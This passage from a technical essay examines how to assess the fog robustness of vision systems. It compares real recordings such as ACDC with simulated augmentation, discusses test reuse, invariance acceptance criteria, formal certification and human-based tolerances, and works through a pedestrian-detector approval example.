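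Testing both models in the real condition separates these two possibilities. ACDC provides a rough example. Five networks trained on Cityscapes without fog scored between 33.5 and 46.4 on the real fog images, and one trained on Cityscapes images with simulated fog scored 45.6. A method that used photographs of real fog as well as simulated fog scored 51.2. The network trained on simulated fog alone did not outscore the best network trained without fog, but this is not a controlled comparison, because the networks may also differ in design and in other aspects of training.

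A control has to match the shipped model in everything except the augmentation, including the length of training and the number of images. Several controls with different random starting weights are better than one, because two runs of the same training procedure can produce somewhat different models. Using several also helps estimate how often fragile models pass. If nine of ten controls fail in real fog but pass in simulated fog, the simulated test is too easy even for models that were not trained on simulated fog.

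### The same streets in fair and bad weather

Matched recordings allow something like an invariance test without simulation. Sakaridis and colleagues drove through Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then repeated each route by day in fair weather. They matched the two drives by GPS position, using an algorithm that aligns whole sequences and so works even when a route crosses itself. The training, validation and test images come from separate areas across all conditions, so a network can't have trained on a test street in different weather.

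The pairs also improved the labels. Annotators first labelled what they could identify in the bad-weather image, then used the fair-weather image and the original video to fill in and correct the rest. This way, even a pedestrian crossing hidden under snow can be labelled reliably. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, which is why such collections are small.

A real pair differs in more than the weather. Other cars are on the road, the viewpoint is only approximately the same, and the camera was mounted in front of the windscreen in fair weather and at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A network may therefore change its output because of the glass or a parked lorry. A tester can restrict the comparison to things that stay in place, such as roads and buildings, and drive the route twice in fair weather to measure how much the output changes anyway. The camera should be behind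 the windscreen on the second drive, so that this baseline includes the effect of the glass. If the output changes for 12% of the pixels between the two fair-weather drives and for 20% between the first drive and one in fog, only the extra eight percentage points can be attributed to the fog.

Sakaridis and colleagues also ran an experiment close to cross-validation, but with real conditions. They trained the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ on one condition at a time and tested it on all four. The same design trained on fair-weather Cityscapes images scored 45.7 in fog, 25.0 at night, 50.0 in rain and 42.0 in snow. The improvements on those scores, in percentage points, were:

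| Trained on | Tested in fog | Tested at night | Tested in rain | Tested in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23.0 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 17.1 |
| Night | 12.8 | 34.2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Rain | 19.5 | 21.0 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| Snow | 13.5 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 28.5 |

Training on any one condition helped with all the others. Training on rain gave 85% of the improvement in fog that training on fog gave (19.5 of 23 points), but only 61% of the improvement at night that training on night images gave. Transfer between these conditions was much better than transfer between the artificial noises in the 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues.

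Some of the improvement must have come from adapting to ACDC's camera and to Swiss roads, which the bad-weather images share and Cityscapes lacks. The windscreen may also have helped networks trained on one of fog, rain or snow to handle the other two. A control trained on labelled fair-weather images from the same camera and region would show how much of the improvement is due to weather.

Real recordings also cover a limited range of conditions. ACDC covers four, one at a time, and includes only stretches where the condition was intense, so it has no snow at night and no light mist. If these four were a random sample of the conditions that matter, a model that passed on all of them would still have an upper bound of 53% on the share of conditions it would fail. But for any condition that can only be simulated badly, one set of real recordings is more useful than many additional families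 of artificial transformations.

### How reuse wears out a test

A held-out test becomes less independent each time a developer uses its result to change the model, and the effect is larger for small samples. Suppose a team tries 20 augmentation recipes that are equally good in general, and the choice of test families gives each score a standard error of 2.6 points, the same as for AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C-bar. The best of the 20 will look almost five points better than it is. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, by contrast, the standard error of a 24% error rate is about 0.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good models would look only about 0.6 points too good. Both overestimates are smaller if the candidates make similar mistakes.

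This may be one reason why ImageNet's photographs have remained useful as a test set after so much reuse, as Recht and colleagues found with ImageNetV2. Their result is a good reason not to discard a large test set just because many people have used it, but a test with 10 or 15 transformations is small.

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse test data, called the reusable holdout. The developer never sees the test data and instead submits each question, such as what a model's error rate is, to a program. If the results on the training data and the test data are close, the program returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added. This way the developer learns little about individual test examples and can ask many more questions before the answers become misleading.

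The method works well when each example has little influence on the result, as with thousands of photographs. With only ten transformation families, a single family can change the result substantially. For example, leaving blue noise out of ImageNet-C-bar cuts AugMix's average gain from 5.3 points to 3.0. Random noise strong enough to hide one family's influence on the result would therefore also hide most differences between augmentation methods.

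For transformations, simpler precautions are more practical. The assessor can record every use of the test families, report only whether the model passed, and limit the number of attempts. After the families have been in use for some time, the assessor can draw a new set by the original procedure and run several older models on both sets. If models tuned with the old set lose more performance on the new one than models that weren't, reuse has probably made the old set unreliable. The same pattern would appear if the training augmentations resembled the old families more than the new ones, so the assessor should compare the distances from the augmentations to both sets before attributing the pattern to reuse.

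## Invariance relations as acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a test result that a system must reach before someone approves it for use. Invariance relations are convenient criteria because a computer can check them on thousands of images overnight, without labels. Liao and colleagues mention preventing unwanted deployment as one use of such tests. But anyone who approves a system relies on a claim about how it will behave later, and the same test result can be good evidence for one such claim and poor evidence for another.

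### Three claims

Suppose a criterion says that when a program called F adds fog, a pedestrian detector's boxes may change on no more than 2% of street images. People could use a pass to support any of three claims:

| Claim | What a pass is worth if the developer trained on F |
|---|---|
| The detector's output stays steady when F adds fog | Good evidence |
| This version handles F's fog no worse than the last one | Good evidence if the developer trained both versions on F in the same way |
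| The detector will find pedestrians in real fog | Weak evidence |

Training on F doesn't undermine the first claim, because the relation is itself the requirement. Whether it undermines the second depends on what changed between the versions. If only the new version was trained on F, its violation rate will probably fall whether or not it is better in real fog. Training on F does undermine the third claim, because a detector that fails in real fog would probably also pass the test.

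Even the first claim needs more detail than a single average. Liao and colleagues compared twelve image classifiers that had almost the same robust accuracy when pictures were rotated by up to 15° either way. They measured how much the signals inside each network differed between every pair of angles. The patterns varied visibly between networks, and the researchers labelled some networks invariant and others not. A fog criterion should therefore set a limit for each density, since the average could be low even if the detector is erratic at one density.

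### What happens when a criterion is published

Once the program, the densities and the 2% limit are published, every developer knows what to add to the training data. Simulated weather is an obvious addition because it is hard for systems to handle. When De Silva and colleagues tested two image search models, weather simulation was one of the two techniques that caused the most failures while producing fairly realistic pictures. However, they tried each technique at only one strength.

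A regulator who only wants steady output should welcome this training, but it removes most of the evidence for the claim about real fog. In the invented example used earlier, 30% of detectors are robust, and training on the test's fog raises the pass rate of fragile ones from 10% to 90%. If 10% of developers train on F before the criterion is published and 90% do so afterwards, and this training is unrelated to robustness, the probability that a passing detector is robust falls from 69% to 34%, even though the detectors are no less robust than before.

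This can happen without cheating, because developers are supposed to build systems that meet the criteria. A regulator can reduce the effect by publishing the claim and the test procedure but keeping the specific transformations secret.

### Circular tests as cheap checks on new versions

A team that updates its detector every week cannot record and label new fog scenes every week. Hammam and colleagues note that a company might first have to send its recording cars to a foggier region. Labelling every pixel took 3.3 hours per image for ACDC, and at that rate 2,000 more scenes would take 6,600 hours. Drawing boxes is quicker, but people still have to do it. An invariance test on 2,000 images takes two detector runs per image, and the team can reuse the same images for every version.

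Reusing the images also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version's output changes on 40 of the 2,000 images and the new version's on 60, with 25 images in common. Then only the old version changes on 15 images, and only the new version changes on 35. If the two versions were equally likely to change, a split at least this unfavorable to the new version would occur about 0.3% of the time. If each version were tested on a separate set of 2,000 images, a difference at least as unfavorable as 40 against 60 would occur about 2% of the time.

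A rise like this is a good reason to stop a release and look for the cause. The lack of a rise is less informative, because continued training on F can keep the score steady even if the new version is worse in real fog.

### Proofs of invariance

An ordinary test samples the settings of a transformation, such as every third degree of rotation, and can miss a failure in between. Formal certification proves that a network gives the right answer at every setting in a range. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, do this for rotation, scaling, brightness and similar changes. For rotation, their method works as follows:

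1. A program called a verifier divides the range of angles into many small intervals.
2. For each interval, it computes the lowest and highest brightness that every pixel could have.
3. It carries these limits through the network layer by layer, which gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each class.
4. It certifies the image if, in every interval, the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class.

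Suppose that for every angle in an interval, the score for "pedestrian" must lie between 2.1 and 3.0 and the score for "cyclist" between 0.4 and 1.9. Then "pedestrian" scores higher than "cyclist" throughout the interval. If the two ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the computed ranges are usually wider than the range of scores the network would actually produce.

Yang and colleagues also build this calculation into training. For each image, the training program picks a random angle, computes the limits for a small interval around it and penalises the network for its worst possible scores. This trains the network directly for the test later used to evaluate it. The proof is still valid, because a network that gives a wrong answer at any angle in the range cannot get a certificate for that image.

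On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10° either way, the verifier certified 63.2% of the 10,000 test images. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 80.5%, so the verifier certified almost four-fifths of the images that the network classified correctly. For handwritten digits and rotations of up to 30°, the certified share was 94.2%. For Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, the better of two networks reached only 17.4% at 5°.

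The researchers also certified networks that steer a car, for camera images rotated by up to 2°. A network trained on rotated images in the ordinary way had an average steering error of 6.07°. Its output may have been fairly steady in practice, but its developers could not have proved it, because the verifier could not narrow the range of possible outputs below the full 180°. Training for certification lowered the average error to 5.36° and the average width of the proven range to 5.43°.

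Some methods handle larger networks but give a weaker guarantee. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certified robustness to rotations of up to 30° for half the inputs from Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues object that such methods, which rely on random sampling, can certify an image wrongly and may need to run the network up to 10,000 times per image.

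A certificate covers every setting in the stated range, but only for the images tested. For other images of the same kind, the 63.2% figure is an estimate with a margin of about one percentage point. It doesn't apply to a rotation of 11° or to fog.

It may not even apply to a tilted camera. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, worked out how a flat scene, such as a road sign, changes in the picture when the camera moves. They then tried to certify existing benchmark networks for such movements, using 100 images from each data set. The shares of images certified, in per cent, were:

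| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |

Roll rotates the picture, while pitch (tilting up or down) and yaw (turning left or right) change its perspective. Durand and colleagues suggest that the networks perform better under roll partly because developers commonly include rotation in data augmentation, but they did not test this explanation. The method checks a somewhat larger set of pictures than the camera movement could produce, so it may fail to certify an image that the network gets right.

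Small details of the transformation also affected the results. Turning the camera brings new parts of the scene into view, which the program has to fill in. For CIFAR-10 images and a yaw of up to 2.5°, the share certified was 34% when the program filled the gaps with black and 42% when it mirrored the rest of the picture. The proof therefore applies to the program's simulated images, which may not exactly match what a real camera would capture.

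Durand and colleagues also examined a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The network had not been trained for robustness, and they could certify only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

In principle, one could certify a detector for a simple formula that adds fog to images. This would greatly strengthen the claim that the detector's output stays steady under that formula, but the claim about real fog would still depend on how well the formula matches it.

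### Tolerances based on what people can see

A criterion must also specify how strong the transformation may be. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* sets this limit by experiment. Its measure of visual change is 0 when people would notice no loss of quality and approaches 1 as the transformation destroys the picture's visual information. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. The experiment covered eight transformations, including frost, noise and blur.

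For each transformation, the researchers estimated how much visual change people tolerated before their answers became significantly worse. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for giving the same answers as on the original pictures. For random colour changes, both limits were only 0.48.

The researchers turned these limits into two requirements. First, a model's accuracy must not drop for image changes within the range that people tolerate. Second, its predictions must stay the same as often across that whole range as they do for barely changed images. The second requirement is an invariance relation and needs no labels once the human experiment is done.

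None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because the test is so strict. A model that satisfies the second requirement exactly, with no difference between slightly and heavily altered pictures, has only a 5% chance of passing. With noise, for example, ResNet-50 preserved about 99.5% of its predictions over the whole range, against a required 99.6%. Given the uncertainty of the estimates, it would have had to beat the required figure by about 0.7 percentage points, which is impossible because the total would exceed 100%. Allowing a small drop, such as half a point, would make the criterion achievable without making it much weaker.

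The researchers also attribute the failures to the models not having trained on the full range of changes that people tolerate. They suggest that augmentation covering this range might enable a model to pass, and leave that for future work. Following this suggestion would make the test circular as evidence about real frost. The human experiment justifies the range of the test, but it doesn't change how often a fragile model passes after training on artificial frost.

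A justified range is still better than an arbitrary one. ImageNet-C leaves out the strongest noise, defocus blur and frost that people can tolerate, so a model that handles only moderate corruption could do well on it and fail a test covering the full human range. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the approach to 14 corruptions over a continuous range. They found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had shown. They also found that some corruptions affect people in similar ways to one another, which could reduce the cost of future experiments.

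The 2022 study based its choice of transformations on CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, and kept the 954 entries that concern the image. An assessor can use the same checklist to look for conditions that no image library offers.

A team testing a pedestrian detector in fog could not reuse the published limits directly. Those limits are for recognising cars under eight transformations, none of which is fog, and the researchers say that a new task or a different kind of image needs new human data. Human performance may also be the wrong standard for safety. If drivers often miss pedestrians in thick fog, a detector that matches their performance will often miss them too.

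### Rules on independent test data

Regulators are still developing rules for learned systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, with guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act.

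The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 applying the general framework to particular fields of aviation. The first proposal comes with "acceptable means of compliance", recognised ways of showing that a product meets the rules. If such a rule named a specific transformation test, developers would have a strong reason to train on it.

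A rule that only forbids developers from training on the test images would still allow a circular test, because a team could add the same fog effect it used in training to new photographs and test on those.

Extending the ban to every transformation used in training would rule out legitimate checks, such as the earlier one on the car's own image compression. It would be better to let the developer's claim determine how independent the test must be from training. New images are enough if the developer claims only that the output stays steady under a transformation. If the developer claims that the system works in real conditions, the test should also include transformations unlike those in training, and recordings of the real conditions wherever these exist.

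### What to ask the developer

An assessor can't apply such a rule without knowing how the developer trained the system. A useful record would include:

- every augmentation program, with its version, its range of settings and the share of training images it altered
- any part of the training that penalised differences between outputs on original and altered images
- the transformations used to choose between candidate models, or to find failures for retraining
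- the origin of any pretrained network, and what its developers have said about its data
- any recordings of the real condition used for training or tuning

The 50 techniques that De Silva and colleagues collected can serve as a checklist. They fall into ten categories, ranging from geometric changes, lighting and added noise to images made by generative models and adversarial attacks. A developer who lists only the program called "fog" may have forgotten a generative model that also produces images of foggy streets.

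Pretraining will remain the least certain part of the record. Developers who want to keep their methods secret can give the record to the assessor in confidence.

The assessor can check part of the record by experiment. Suppose the detector's output changes on 1.4% of images when program F adds fog, but on 12% when a different program adds fog with the same visibility. The developer may have trained the detector on F's fog without saying so, or the second program's fog may be harder. To tell which is more likely, the assessor should run both programs on a detector known to have trained on neither. If that detector's output changes about equally often with both, undisclosed training on F is the more likely explanation.

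### A pedestrian detector in fog

Suppose a carmaker wants to approve a pedestrian detector for fog with a visibility of 50 to 200 m (the numbers in this example are invented). The carmaker's first criterion is that fog added by program F may change the detector's output on no more than 2% of street images. The output changes on 28 of 2,000 images, or 1.4%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.9%, so the detector passes.

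The carmaker then asks for the training record. The developer had added F's fog to a fifth of the training images, at the same densities as in the test, and had chosen, from twenty networks, the one with the lowest violation rate under F. The network had also been pretrained on images from the web. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the network's output is steady under F, but at the pass rates used earlier, it raises the probability of real-world robustness only from 30% to 32%.

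Next, an assessor lists 30 transformation families that are unlike the recorded augmentations, and draws ten of them at random once the detector is finished. The transformations don't move pedestrians, so the labels of the clear images still apply. The detector passes on a family if it misses at most five percentage points more pedestrians than it does on the unaltered images. It passes on nine families and fails on the tenth, a smeared lens. With 95% confidence, it would fail on no more than ten of the 30. The result is modest evidence that the detector can cope with unfamiliar image changes, and the smeared-lens failure gives the developer a specific fault to fix.

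The decision about fog depends mainly on recordings of real fog. Hammam and colleagues point out that developers can generate as many simulated weather images as they need for training, which leaves the scarce real images for validation and testing. The carmaker has recordings of 60 drives in fog, on roads and days absent from the developer's data. Each drive includes 20 labelled pedestrians within 40 m of the car. Before the test, the carmaker decides to analyse two ranges of visibility separately and to require 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than 10% of pedestrians in each.

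| Visibility | Drives | Pedestrians | Missed | Share missed | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 m | 40 | 800 | 40 | 5% | 7.2% |
| 50 to 100 m | 20 | 400 | 44 | 11% | 15.4% |
| Both | 60 | 1,200 | 84 | 7% | 9.1% |

The upper limits account for pedestrians on the same drive sharing the same fog, streets and camera. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as it would be for 1,200 unrelated pedestrians. Ignoring this correlation would understate the uncertainty.

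The detector would pass on the combined figure, but it fails in the denser fog. In the fog simulated by F, it missed only 4% of pedestrians at either density, so the simulation would not have revealed the problem.

The carmaker must also limit false alarms, because a detector that draws boxes everywhere would miss no pedestrians. Hammam and colleagues measure both the "vanishing ratio", which is the share of real objects that the model misses, and the "fabrication ratio", which is the share of its detections that are false. In the lighter fog, the detector found 760 pedestrians and drew 40 false boxes, so both ratios are 5%.

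The carmaker approves the detector for the lighter fog only and rewords the criterion:

> In recordings of real fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 m, from roads and days not used in training or tuning, the detector must miss no more than 10% of pedestrians within 40 m, with 95% confidence. No more than 10% of its boxes may be false. For each later version, fog added by program F may change the output on no more than 2% of street images.

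The result supports the claim that the detector misses no more than about 7% of nearby pedestrians in single images, in fog of this kind and with roads and cameras like those used for the recordings. It doesn't cover denser fog, or fog at night if all the drives took place by day. Whether a 10% limit is safe enough depends on the rest of the car, which may have radar and will usually get several chances to detect each person.

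The test with program F remains in the criterion as a check on updates. If the violation rate rises significantly in a new version, the carmaker holds that version back until someone has found the cause. If the developer changes the augmentations, the pretrained network or the camera, the carmaker repeats the real-fog test. It uses new recordings if the developer has used the old results to improve the detector.
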